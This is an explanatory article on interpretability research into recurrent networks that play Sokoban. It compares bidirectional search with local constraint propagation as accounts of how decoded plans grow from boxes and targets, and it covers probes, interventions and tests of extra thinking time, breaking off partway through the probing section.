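# Plans that grow from both boxes and targets in Sokoban-playing recurrent networks

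## Sokoban, the network and the two agents studied

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. Computer scientists use it to test planning because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban by trial and error alone. The network had no built-in planning procedure, yet it solved 99% of a set of test levels it had not seen in training.

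Two groups have since studied networks of the same design. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained one for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and decoded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, trained another for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then analysed the second network's weights, the numbers set during training, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). In both networks, the activations hold a route for a box before the box moves. Parts of the route grow forward from the box and others grow backward from the target until they join.

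### The game

The player, or agent, moves one square at a time: up, down, left or right. Moving into a square that holds a box pushes the box one square further in the same direction. If a wall or a second box stands behind it, nothing moves. The agent can never pull. A small level with a single box is enough to show the consequences (# is wall, A the agent, B the box, T the target, and dots are floor):

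```
#######
#.....#
#AB...#
#.....#
#...T.#
#######
```

The shortest solution takes six moves. The agent pushes the box right twice, takes two steps to reach the square above it, and pushes it down twice. A third push to the right at the start would make the level unsolvable, because the box would be against the right-hand wall and the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it back. The box could then move only up and down a column with no target.

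The levels in the research have four boxes, four targets and interior walls on an 8x8 playable area, so boxes can also block one another or shut the agent out of part of the board. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

The agent earns +1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns +10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount at every step, 0.1 in Taufeeque and colleagues' set-up and 0.01 in those of Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues. On the level above, the six-move solution would earn 10.4 under the first scheme and 10.94 under the second, a small difference. The difference is larger on long levels. An episode can last about 120 steps, and at 0.1 per step the penalties add up to 12, more than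 the reward for finishing.

Both agents trained on levels from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues at DeepMind generated and released. The easiest grade, "unfiltered", comes directly from a random level generator and includes 900,000 training levels. It contains some difficult levels too, because nobody removed them. To make the medium grade, the group trained a small network whose memory they wiped at every step, generated new levels, and kept those that this network failed ten times. The hard grade consists of 3,332 levels of medium type that a larger and better-trained network also failed ten times. "Hard" therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family, and is only loosely related to solution length.

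### The network

Guez and colleagues named their architecture Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its basic operation is the convolution, which computes a new value for each square from the values in a small window around it. The convolution uses the same set of weights, called a kernel, for every square. A first stage of convolutions, the encoder, turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers with one position per square.

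The encoder's output goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. Each layer carries two grids of numbers from one update to the next, the cell state *c* and the hidden state *h*. Both have a position for every square of the board and, in the networks at issue here, 32 numbers at each position. One of those 32 numbers, taken across all positions, forms a board-shaped grid of its own: a channel. In its standard form the update of a layer is

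c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

where ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. Convolutions over the layer's inputs produce the four grids *f*, *i*, *j* and *o*. The first sets how much of the old cell state survives, *i* and *j* together set what the layer adds to it, and *o* sets how much of the result appears in the hidden state, which is the part that other layers receive.

A layer has several inputs: the encoder's output, its own hidden state from the previous update, and the hidden state of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous update instead. One pass through the whole stack is a tick, and the network runs several ticks for every step, that is, for every move in the game. If F stands for one tick, *e* for the encoded board and *s* for all the cell and hidden states together, a step with three ticks is

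s(t) = F(F(F(s(t−1), e(t)), e(t)), e(t))

The weights are the same at every tick but differ between layers. The state persists between steps, so a half-finished route is still there when the next step begins. In the notation DRC(D,N), D is the number of layers and N is the number of ticks. Both groups mainly studied DRC(3,3).

Kernel size limits how fast information can spread. With a 3x3 kernel, one application of a layer carries information from a square only to its eight neighbours. Three layers and three ticks make nine applications in sequence, so a signal that passes up through the layers can travel nine squares before the next move, enough to cross the board, while one that stays within a single layer can travel only three. In the FAR.AI network, the encoder extends this reach. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that its two 4x4 convolutions, combined with a layer's own kernel, amount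 to a single 9x9 window on the image, so a box can affect a layer's activations four squares away in the first tick.

The network also has a shortcut called "pool-and-inject". For every channel, it computes the mean and the maximum over the whole board, mixes these numbers linearly, and feeds the result back to all positions at the next tick. The pooled numbers contain no locations, so a channel's maximum is the same whether the strong value is beside a box or in the far corner. Pooling can spread a fact about the board as a whole almost at once, but information about which squares a route uses has to travel from square to square. When Guez and colleagues removed extras like this one at a time, performance dropped only marginally.

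After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's hidden state with the encoded board and flattens everything into one list. It uses this list to compute a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the reward still to come (the value).

The board-shaped memory appears to matter a good deal. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels, while a version with ordinary LSTM layers, whose memory is a flat list without positions, solved 74%. A large feedforward network without any memory solved 96%, so recurrence alone does not explain the difference.

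### What "model-free" leaves out

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that its actions bring in more reward. Both groups used an actor-critic method called IMPALA, in which the change to the policy's weights after a move *a* is proportional to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

Here *g* is the return credited to the move, calculated from the rewards that followed it, *v* is the value the network estimated beforehand, and π(a) is the probability it gave to the move. The update makes the move more likely in similar situations if *g* is higher than *v*, and less likely if *g* is lower. The formula has no term that scores predictions of the board after a move.

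The training is model-free in that sense, unlike systems that are built to plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is given the rules of the game and runs a tree search over future positions. Its successor MuZero learns a model of the game but still uses it in a search procedure that people wrote. A DRC has no built-in function that takes a board and a move and returns the next board, and no list of candidate positions to expand and compare. Bush and colleagues therefore place it in a class of its own among planning agents, with no explicit world model and no explicit search algorithm.

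The word "explicit" matters there because the label describes how people built and trained the network, not what the trained weights compute. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the Bush study for a wider audience, suggests that the grid of activations can partly serve as a model, since its positions line up with the squares of the board and hold predictions about where the agent and the boxes will go. According to the summary, this falls short of a true world model because the network does not approximate the full dynamics of the game. Guez and colleagues had avoided the issue by defining planning through behaviour, including the ability to benefit from extra thinking time, but this definition cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

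### Two agents

The two DRC(3,3) networks have broadly the same architecture and were trained on the same levels with the same learning algorithm, but they differ in several other ways.

| | Agent of Bush and colleagues | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8x8 symbolic board; each square is in one of seven states | 10x10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Edge of the board | no border of walls | walls all round an 8x8 playable area |
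| Encoder kernels | 3x3 | two layers of 4x4 |
| Moves | four directions, or stay put | four directions |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training length | 250 million transitions | about 2 billion steps |
| Training levels | 900,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels | the same |

Some of these differences could well affect how routes form. For example, a route has to stop at the edge of the board. The FAR.AI images mark the edge with wall pixels like those of any other wall, whereas the Bush agent has only the zeros that pad its convolutions there, so the weights that end a route at the edge probably differ. The FAR.AI agent's larger penalty per step also favors short solutions more strongly. Despite its much shorter training, the Bush agent ended up a strong player, solving 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels.

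The most detailed pictures of routes growing from both ends come from the Bush agent. The analysis of weights covers one FAR.AI network in depth, with checks on four others from separate training runs, but does not cover the Bush agent. An account of how plans form that draws on both agents therefore combines findings from different networks, and a finding about one agent is at best a reasonable guess about the other until somebody repeats it there. The research groups are also not wholly independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three studies.

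### Reading and editing the activations

Neither group could simply look at the grids and see a plan. Their first tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen fact out of the activations. The fact that matters most for routes is the box push direction of a square: the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, or NEVER. For the six-move solution above, the labels are these, with the first arrow on the square where the box starts and NEVER wherever there is no arrow:

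```
#######
#.....#
#A>>v.#
#...v.#
#...T.#
#######
```

A companion label, the agent approach direction, records from which side the agent will next step onto a square. To train a probe, Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 levels, recorded its cell states, and filled in the labels afterwards from what the agent had done. The smallest probe takes the 32 numbers at one position in one layer, multiplies them by a learned vector for each of the five possible labels, and picks the label with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, far too few to work out a Sokoban solution. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has already computed the label. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, a probe's success does not prove that the network uses the information. The probe might pick up a by-product that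 has no influence on the next move.

To test for use, researchers intervene: they change the activations while the network is running and watch what the agent does. In the example, one could add the probe's vector for DOWN at the box's square. If the agent then walked round and pushed the box down first, that would be evidence that the stored direction guides its behaviour. Bush and colleagues did it in just this additive way, *g* ← *g* + *w*, where *g* is the cell state at one position and *w* the probe's vector for the desired label. As a control they added random vectors of similar size, since any large enough disturbance might change a move. The FAR.AI group used a more measured edit, which raises the score of the desired label to a fixed level α, leaves it alone if it is already there, and sets the scores of the competing labels to zero. With *p* for the probe's vector and *h* for the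 activations, the first part is

h ← h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

In their own network, Taufeeque and colleagues later found that many individual channels, which they call path channels, represent directions of movement, so researchers can read and edit them without a probe.

With these tools one can observe segments, which are connected pieces of a route that do not yet link a box to a target. In the drawn level, a forward segment might consist of the two arrows to the right and a backward segment of the two arrows down. These segments fit together because the second push to the right moves the box to the square where the downward arrows begin. The level also has a solution, two moves longer, in which the agent pushes the box down first and then right along the bottom row. A forward segment could therefore also lead down from the box, and a backward segment could reach the target from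 the left. Some pairs never meet, such as the rightward forward segment and the backward segment along the bottom row. The network has to end up with matching segments and discard the rest, but no part of the DRC was designed to do this, which raises the question of how two segments become one plan.

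## What bidirectional search and local constraint propagation each predict

Bush and colleagues compared the growth of segments in their agent to parallelized bidirectional search, in which several routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time. The same pictures could also arise if each square adjusted its own direction until it fit the directions next to it. A route would then appear even though nothing in the network had compared a forward segment with a backward one. Computer scientists call this constraint propagation. The two procedures are more alike than their names suggest, so it helps to work out in advance which observations could distinguish them.

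### Bidirectional search

A search problem has a set of states, a start state, one or more goal states, and actions. T(s, a) is the state that action *a* produces in state *s*. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal.

Bidirectional search keeps two sets of states. The set F holds the states it has reached from the start, and the set B holds the states from which it already knows a way to a goal. At first F contains only the start state and B only the goal states. The frontier of each set consists of the states whose neighbours the algorithm has not yet generated. A round of search expands one frontier:

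forward: for every *s* in the frontier of F and every action *a*, add T(s, a) to F

backward: for every *s* in the frontier of B, add to B every state *r* from which some action leads to *s*

The algorithm stores a pointer from each new state to the state it came from. After each round, it runs the meeting test, which checks whether F and B share a state. If they share a state *m*, the pointers in F lead from *m* back to the start, and the pointers in B lead from *m* to a goal. Joining the two chains at *m* gives the solution.

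Bidirectional search can generate far fewer states than forward search. If every state has *b* successors and the solution takes *d* actions, a forward search generates up to b^d states, while two searches of half the depth generate up to 2b^(d/2). For b = 4 and d = 20, that is about a trillion states for forward search and two million for bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues think Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to start from, and many other environments have no such pair.

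### Whole boards and single routes

A Sokoban state consists of the squares occupied by the boxes and the agent. Four boxes can be placed in an empty 8x8 area in 635,376 ways, and each placement leaves 60 squares for the agent, which makes about 38 million states. Many of these differ only in where the agent stands, so Botea, Müller and Schaeffer, in *Using Abstraction for Planning in Sokoban*, treat two states as equivalent if the boxes are on the same squares and the agent can walk from one spot to the other. In the empty 8x8 area, this reduces the count to slightly more than 635,376.

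A search for one box's route that ignores the agent and the other boxes has only 64 states, one for each square the box can be on. The arrows that probes decode are closer to this kind of search, because they do not give the order of the pushes or the positions of the other boxes at the time. Two route segments can meet as soon as one ends where the other begins, whereas two frontiers of whole positions meet only if all four boxes match and the agent is in the same region of the board. "The network performs bidirectional search" could refer to either kind of search, and the claim is far stronger if it refers to whole positions.

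Searching backward in Sokoban also requires pulling boxes, which the game does not allow. In a push, the agent moves from square 1 to square 2 while the box moves from 2 to 3. In reverse, the agent moves from 2 to 1 and the box follows it from 3 to 2. A pull needs a free square behind the agent. A backward search starts from the solved board, with a box on every target, and pulls the boxes away.

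Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, built a solver that explicitly searches both backward and forward. Its search procedure and the features it uses to judge positions are hand-designed, but the weights on those features are learned. The backward search only has to pull every box off the targets, to anywhere on the board, which is easier than retracing the whole solution. It builds a tree of positions, and the branch leading to the highest-valued leaf becomes the backward plan. A forward search from the real starting position then uses hints from this plan. One hint is the largest number of boxes that the current position shares with any position in the backward plan. Another counts the boxes already on targets in the order that the plan implies.

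The solver trained on 155 beginner levels and solved 88 of the 90 levels in XSokoban, a standard test set much harder than Boxoban. It solved 60 without hints, and 82 with only the shared-boxes hint and the most basic features. Shoham and Elidan also gave the forward learner extra practice from positions near the goal, but this helped only slightly. They attribute the small gain to differences between the start and end of a level, since a player often has to push boxes away from the targets before packing them.

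This design is looser than the textbook one. The backward search finishes before the forward search begins, and it passes on a single line of positions instead of a whole frontier. The solver still has something like a meeting test, because a distance of zero to the backward plan means it has found a solution. But the forward search can also succeed without reaching the plan. The solver is useful here mainly as a clear case, because we don't have to infer from activations that it stores whole positions, generates new ones by the rules of the game, and compares forward positions with backward ones.

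### Constraint propagation

A constraint problem has variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules about which values can occur together. Constraint propagation removes a value from a variable's set if it would make a rule impossible to satisfy with the remaining values of the other variables. Each removal may rule out other values, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes.

For routes in Sokoban, each square can be a variable with the values UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER, the same five labels as the box push direction. A simple set of rules might be:

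- A push needs a square without a wall in front of the box and another behind it, where the agent can stand.
- A box that is not yet on a target has an arrow on its square.
- An arrow leads into a target or into another square with an arrow, and that next arrow does not point straight back.
- An arrow stands on a box's square, or an arrow on a neighbouring square leads into it.
- An arrow leads into every empty target, and the target's own label is NEVER.

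These rules simplify the game, since a box must sometimes be pushed across one target to reach another. But they are local, and Sokoban is mostly local too. Bush and colleagues chose to probe for facts about single squares partly because a square's next state depends on its neighbours. When the agent pushes a box, it also depends on a square one step further away.

### The same corridor worked both ways

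Take a corridor one square wide, with walls at both ends. The agent is on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 8. The box needs six pushes to the right, one from each of squares 2 to 7.

```
square         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
board          A  B  .  .  .  .  .  T
at the start   .  >  .  .  .  .  >  .
extension 1    .  >  >  .  .  >  >  .
extension 2    .  >  >  >  >  >  >  .
```

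In a bidirectional search, the arrow on square 2 is the first forward move and the arrow on square 7 is the last push, which the search finds by pulling the box off the target. Two extensions at each end complete the route. The forward arrows bring the box to square 5 and the backward arrows start from square 5, so both searches have reached the same state and the meeting test succeeds. A search from the box alone would need five extensions to get from the arrow on square 2 to the arrow on square 7.

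Constraint propagation produces the same three rows of arrows. The walls rule out UP and DOWN everywhere. In square 1 they also rule out LEFT, which leads into the end wall, and RIGHT, which would leave the agent no room to push, so its label must be NEVER. Square 2 holds a box and needs an arrow. LEFT would lead into square 1, where the route would stop, so only RIGHT remains. An arrow must also lead into the target, and it can only come from square 7. In the next round, square 3 must continue the route from square 2, and square 6 must supply the arrow into square 7. The round after that fixes squares 4 and 5 in the same way. Without the rules about what leads into an arrow or a target, the deduction would start only at the box and take the same five rounds as a forward search.

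So growth from both ends, the most striking feature of the decoded plans, follows from either account. The corridor is too easy a test because every step in it has only one possible outcome. Now let the box have two equally short routes to a target diagonally below it:

```
B x
y T
```

Ignoring longer detours, the box can go right and then down through *x*, or down and then right through *y*. Propagation reduces the box's square to RIGHT or DOWN, *x* to DOWN or NEVER, and *y* to RIGHT or NEVER, then stops because every remaining label has some support. Only two of the eight combinations are routes, so picking each square's label by an independent coin toss would produce a route one time in four.

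A bidirectional search would resolve the tie by following its pointers in each direction from whichever meeting point it used, which would give a complete route. A constraint solver usually guesses a value, propagates the consequences, and takes the guess back if it leads to a contradiction, which is itself a form of search. In a network with graded activations, the two directions at a square can instead inhibit each other, so that a small initial advantage grows until only one remains, and the neighbouring squares then adjust. Taufeeque and colleagues found a winner-takes-all mechanism of this kind in the FAR.AI network's weights. Both accounts are compatible with the network having a mechanism that settles ties.

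### Why the two accounts overlap

The overlap goes deeper than similar pictures. Breadth-first search, which expands all the states at one distance before going further, can run on a grid entirely by messages between neighbours. Let d(q) be the number of pushes needed to bring the box to square *q*. Set it to 0 at the box and to infinity everywhere else, and repeat

d(q) ← min( d(q), 1 + min d(n) )

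where the inner minimum is over the neighbours *n* from which a push to *q* is possible. Each round adds one layer of the search. When the numbers stop changing, every square the box can reach except its starting square satisfies d(q) = 1 + min d(n), a constraint between neighbours. The same computation is therefore a breadth-first search and a settling of local constraints.

A second grid of numbers can hold distances to the target, and any square with a finite number in both grids is where the searches have met. In the corridor, square 5 gets 3 from each side, for the correct total of six pushes. The path can also be recovered locally by a mark that spreads outward from the meeting square, moving at each step to a neighbour whose distance is one lower. Small convolution kernels applied repeatedly are well suited to all of these operations. Bush and colleagues point out that standard planning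 algorithms expand one node at a time, whereas a convolution can extend many routes in one tick.

Searching from both ends reduces the number of states explored much less for a single box on a grid than in a tree of whole positions. On an open grid, 85 squares lie within six steps of a point, and at most 50 lie within three steps of either of two points. For a network that updates all squares at once, the time saved matters more, because two segments growing towards each other need only about half as many rounds. A network that has to act within a few ticks could learn to grow plans from both ends for that reason alone, whether or not it had a separate operation for comparing the segments.

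Both accounts also predict that an agent will need more thinking steps when the obstacle that makes a move a mistake is farther away. A search takes longer to reach the obstacle, and constraint propagation takes longer to transmit its effect. An agent that needs more thinking steps in longer corridors is therefore doing some computation that spreads over the board, but the delay doesn't show which of the two procedures it is using.

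### What the two studies require of planning and search

Under Bush and colleagues' working definition, an agent is planning if it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence what it does. This definition is looser than the usual one in reinforcement learning, which also requires an explicit world model. It is close to one used in neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

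Constraint propagation could satisfy all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. The settled arrows would be a plan, and they could control the agent's moves. Whether the network also evaluates plans depends on how strictly evaluation is defined. Local rules can make a network drop a blocked route, since an arrow that leads into a wall loses its support, but they cannot take a complete candidate plan and judge where it leads. Bush and colleagues use the weaker definition, accepting an agent that avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. Their conditions are a reasonable test for planning, but meeting them would not show that the network plans by search.

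In an appendix on search algorithms, Taufeeque and colleagues give a more specific list of four components:

- a representation of states;
- a transition model, which defines the states that each action can lead to;
- a heuristic, which decides what to expand next;
- a value function, which decides between plans when the search ends.

In the search algorithm A*, the heuristic is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and the final choice depends on the actual path length. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that parts of the trained DRC correspond to all four components.

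How much this establishes depends on what counts as a state. If states are squares, the local distance rule above has all four items in rudimentary form: the grid, the moves between neighbours, expansion in order of distance, and a preference for the smallest number. If states are whole positions, the requirement is much harder to meet, because the transition model would have to track all the boxes and the agent together. The list also omits a test for whether the two ends of a bidirectional search have met, so a network could have every item on it and still leave the joining of segments unexplained.

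### Cases where the predictions differ

Deadlocks, positions from which the level is unsolvable, are one place to look. Botea and colleagues describe a range from a single stuck box to blockades involving boxes scattered over the whole board, so a route can look sound in every small area of the board and still be impossible. They gave a planning program a database of every deadlock pattern that fits in a 5x4 area and let it treat tunnels as single units, but it still solved only one of 90 standard problems, partly because it missed the larger patterns.

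Bush and colleagues built a level with such a route by hand. The short way to a target leads down into a corridor and then right. But once the box is in the corridor, it blocks the agent from reaching the square where the agent must stand to push it right. A search over whole-board positions would never accept this route. Local rules would accept it, unless information about the blockage spread back to the box through the arrows for the agent's own path. A search for one box at a time would also accept it, so this level helps distinguish whole-board search from the other two possibilities but does little to distinguish those two from each other.

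Two boxes heading for the same target present a similar problem. A search over whole positions rules this out, because no position has two boxes on one square. A search that finds a route for each box separately can produce two complete routes to one target, which it must then compare. Under local rules, the routes might merge before they reach the target, with two arrows leading into the same square and one shared path from there. The rules above allow this, and a rule against it would also forbid a legitimate plan in which two boxes pass through the same corridor one after the other.

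Closed loops are a cleaner test. Every arrow in the loop below leads into another arrow and has one leading into it, so the loop satisfies all the rules if the surrounding squares are free, even with no box in it.

```
> v
^ <
```

Search with pointers cannot produce a stable loop, because each pointer leads to a state that the search reached earlier. The distance rule also excludes one, because the distances would have to keep rising forever around the loop. A stable loop would therefore be evidence against stored pointers and distances, and for plain agreement between neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues show one plan stuck in a loop, but they used a 40x40 board and multiplied some of the network's weights by 1.4, so it is weak evidence about normal play.

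The most direct test of how the two segments join is at the square where they meet. If the network checks for a meeting, the match should trigger a process that occurs nowhere else on the route, and preventing the match should leave two intact segments that the agent does not use. If the network uses only local rules, the border between the segments is like any other pair of neighbouring squares. The table lists these predictions for idealized versions of each procedure, and a trained network may well mix the two.

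| Observation | Bidirectional search over whole positions | Bidirectional search over squares, one box at a time | Local constraint propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected candidates | The search drops a line of positions and continues from another stored position | A stored alternative route takes over from the failed one | Support disappears from the square that breaks a rule outward, one neighbour per round |
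| Locally sound but globally impossible routes | Never part of a finished plan | Accepted unless a further check covers the agent and the other boxes | Accepted unless a chain of neighbouring labels carries the problem to the route |
| Conflicts between boxes | Two boxes never share a target | Two complete routes may claim one target until a comparison reassigns a box | Routes may merge, and a conflict appears only where labels clash |
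| Closed loops | Impossible | Impossible | Possible, and stable without a box or target |
| The meeting square | A match of all boxes and the agent's region triggers recovery of the path | A match on one square triggers recovery of the route | The same rules apply as at every other square |

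## Behavioural tests: what extra thinking time changes

Bidirectional search and constraint propagation both take several rounds to finish, so if a DRC's routes grow by either procedure, the agent should play better when it gets more ticks before its first move. Guez and colleagues tested this in 2019, before anyone had decoded a plan from the network. They also tested whether the agent could cope with unfamiliar levels and learn from few examples, two other abilities they expected of a planner.

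### The tests of 2019

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with three networks whose designs imitate a planning procedure. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model of the game. ATreeC builds a small tree of predicted states. VIN imitates value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the values of neighbouring states.

| Network | Planning procedure built in | Test levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
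|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| I2A | simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | tree of predicted states | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planners. I2A had reached 90% in its original experiments, where it had a model trained in advance and unlimited new levels. VIN was built for navigation and needed extra parts to play Sokoban at all. On a 32x32 grid navigation task, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3), which overtook it only later. The large feedforward network without memory also beat all three planners, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

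Explicit search still did better on hard levels if it had enough time. A DRC(9,1) solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while Levin tree search, using move suggestions from a small DRC(1,1), solved 94% in ten hours.

The results on unfamiliar levels are more telling. Guez and colleagues trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, performance dropped by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), compared with a reported 34% for I2A. DRC(3,3) also generalised better from a small training set. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). A procedure that builds a route for each box would carry over to extra boxes in this way, but a good set of rules of thumb about small areas of the board might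 too.

To test the effect of extra thinking time, the group made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels and found an improvement of about 5%. A network with an ordinary LSTM memory did not improve, so waiting does not help every recurrent network.

### Where the 4.7% figure comes from

Taufeeque and colleagues write that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, and they credit this result to Guez and colleagues. But the text of the 2019 paper gives only "about 5%", for up to ten steps. The 4.7% figure almost certainly comes from the FAR.AI agent, which solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels without thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also sorted levels by what changed after six thinking steps, and the categories for solved levels add up to 81.3%, which is 4.7 percentage points higher.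 The figure is therefore a second measurement, on a separately trained network, and it agrees well with the first.

Extra thinking time helps overall but makes the agent do worse on some levels. With six thinking steps, 6.87% of levels went from failed to solved, and 2.23% went from solved to failed. The agent solved another 19.0% with a higher return than before and 5.3% with a lower one. In one level where the return fell, the agent started with a different box after thinking and had to walk back for the next one. The benefit also shrinks slightly beyond 16 steps. A search that stopped once it found a valid solution would not lose levels it had already solved, so the extra thinking must sometimes disturb a plan that would have worked.

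### Which levels benefit

Thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve them, and the groups that needed more steps had longer optimal solutions on average. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps pushes a box one square to the right, then goes to fetch another, but a third can no longer reach its target. After six thinking steps, it moves the boxes in an order that works.

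This suggests that extra thinking time helps mainly by avoiding an early mistake that cannot be undone. It also fits the way decoded plans improve from tick to tick, since an agent that acts on a half-finished route may make a push that completing the route would have ruled out.

Taufeeque and colleagues solved the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, and found hardly any relation between the number of positions it expanded and the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. They take this as a sign that the DRC works differently from A*. It is weak evidence about whether the DRC searches at all, because a network that extends many routes at once could be searching and still need time in proportion to the route's length.

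The ability to use extra time appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it at points throughout training by subtracting the agent's success rate with no thinking steps from its rate with eight. Most of the gain had appeared by 70 million steps, about 3.5% of the full run. At 100 million steps the agent still solved only 47.9% of medium levels without extra time, so it continued to improve in other ways long after it could use thinking steps. The gain grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

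The Bush agent also starts to benefit from extra thinking time early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million transitions for the first 50 million and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The copies benefited reliably from the extra time only once probes could read the future directions of the agent and the boxes from their activations. Both abilities improve with training, so the correlation alone does not show that one depends on the other.

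The benefit of extra thinking time declined on medium levels while the agent was still getting better at them. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network learned when to take extra time on its own.

### Pacing before a push

The FAR.AI agent has no action for standing still, but it can waste moves by stepping away and coming back, and Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often does. They define a cycle as a return to an earlier game state, with the agent and every box on the same squares as before. After merging overlapping cycles, they counted 13,702 on the medium validation levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

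Moving one square away and back in a cycle incurs 0.2 in penalties, and because training discounts later rewards, the delay also reduces the value of the finishing bonus. But the bonus is 10, so a short delay can still be worthwhile if it helps the agent avoid enough unsolvable positions. If the agent cycles for this reason, giving it thinking time by other means should make the cycling unnecessary.

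Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps of play. In a second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps and made it take N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for 30 steps or more. So in most cases, walking the cycle did little except give the agent more time to think.

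The plans decoded during cycles also fit this explanation. On hard levels, the box directions that a probe read at the start of a cycle had an F1 score (accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 51%, compared with 68% at matching moments outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step in cycles and 0.60 outside them. The two groups overlapped considerably, so some cycles may have been accidents.

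The strongest evidence that training rewards the delay comes from new training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues added an action that does nothing and trained agents for 800 million steps with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for using it. The penalty for every ordinary move stayed at 0.1. The lower the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles, including steps of doing nothing, stayed about the same or fell slightly. This total leaves out cycles after the last box placement, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable often circles until time runs out. If the cycles had been just clumsiness, a way to wait with a lower penalty should not have replaced them.

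Taufeeque and colleagues call the behaviour "purposeful". The experiments support that word in the sense that delaying helps the agent on balance and training preserves the behaviour. They don't show that some part of the network detects that the plan is unfinished and makes the agent wait. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent may move back and forth because it has no strong preference for any push until a route is complete.

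The agent already takes extra time on some levels by pacing, so the 4.7-point gain from forced thinking steps measures only the benefit of adding more. The full contribution of the early ticks is probably larger.

### How far ahead a plan can reach

Solution length is a crude measure of how far a plan has to reach, since long levels differ from short ones in many other respects. A cleaner test would vary only the distance to the information that the agent needs. The idea is easy to see in a small level with two boxes (B) and two targets (T):

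```
###########
#...#######
#AB.T..B.T#
###########
```

Two pushes to the right put the near box on its target and earn a point immediately, but the box then blocks the corridor, and the agent can never get past it to push the far box onto its target. To solve the level, the agent must first move up and walk around the near box, then go down the corridor, push the far box onto its target, and come back for the near one.

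Lengthening the corridor would move the far box further away without changing the trap. If the network recognises the trap from the general look of the board, or if the warning travels through the pool-and-inject shortcut, it should need no extra thinking steps. The number of steps should rise with the corridor's length if the network works out the agent's path by a process that spreads from square to square.

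More thinking time does not always let a plan reach further, at least in the FAR.AI agent. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on zigzag levels, where the agent has to push boxes across the board through a series of lanes. The network's normal output stage accepts only 10x10 boards, so they replaced it with probes that predict the next move. The agent solved every such level up to 15x15 and none from 16x16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route. The probes may be partly responsible, since they matched the original output stage's choice of move only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. If they are not, the failure would mean that the network cannot extend a route indefinitely, whereas a textbook search with enough memory could.

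Bush and colleagues attribute the improvement of plans during thinking steps to the agent "searching deeper". If the agent needed more steps at greater distances, that would fit deeper search and local propagation equally well. A more informative test would keep the corridor's length fixed and add dead-end side passages. If the agent then needed more thinking steps, it would suggest that the network tries the branches one at a time. If it needed no more, the network could still be following all the branches in parallel or settling local constraints, and distinguishing between these would require examining the activations or the weights.

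## Probing: watching plans grow from boxes and targets

Bush and colleagues trained their probes to read the box push direction and the agent approach direction of every square. For the level with the six-move solution, the labels before the first move are these:

```
box push direction      agent approach direction

#######                 #######
#.....#                 #..^>.#
#A>>v.#                 #A>>v.#
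#...v.#                 #...v.#
#...T.#                 #...T.#
#######                 #######
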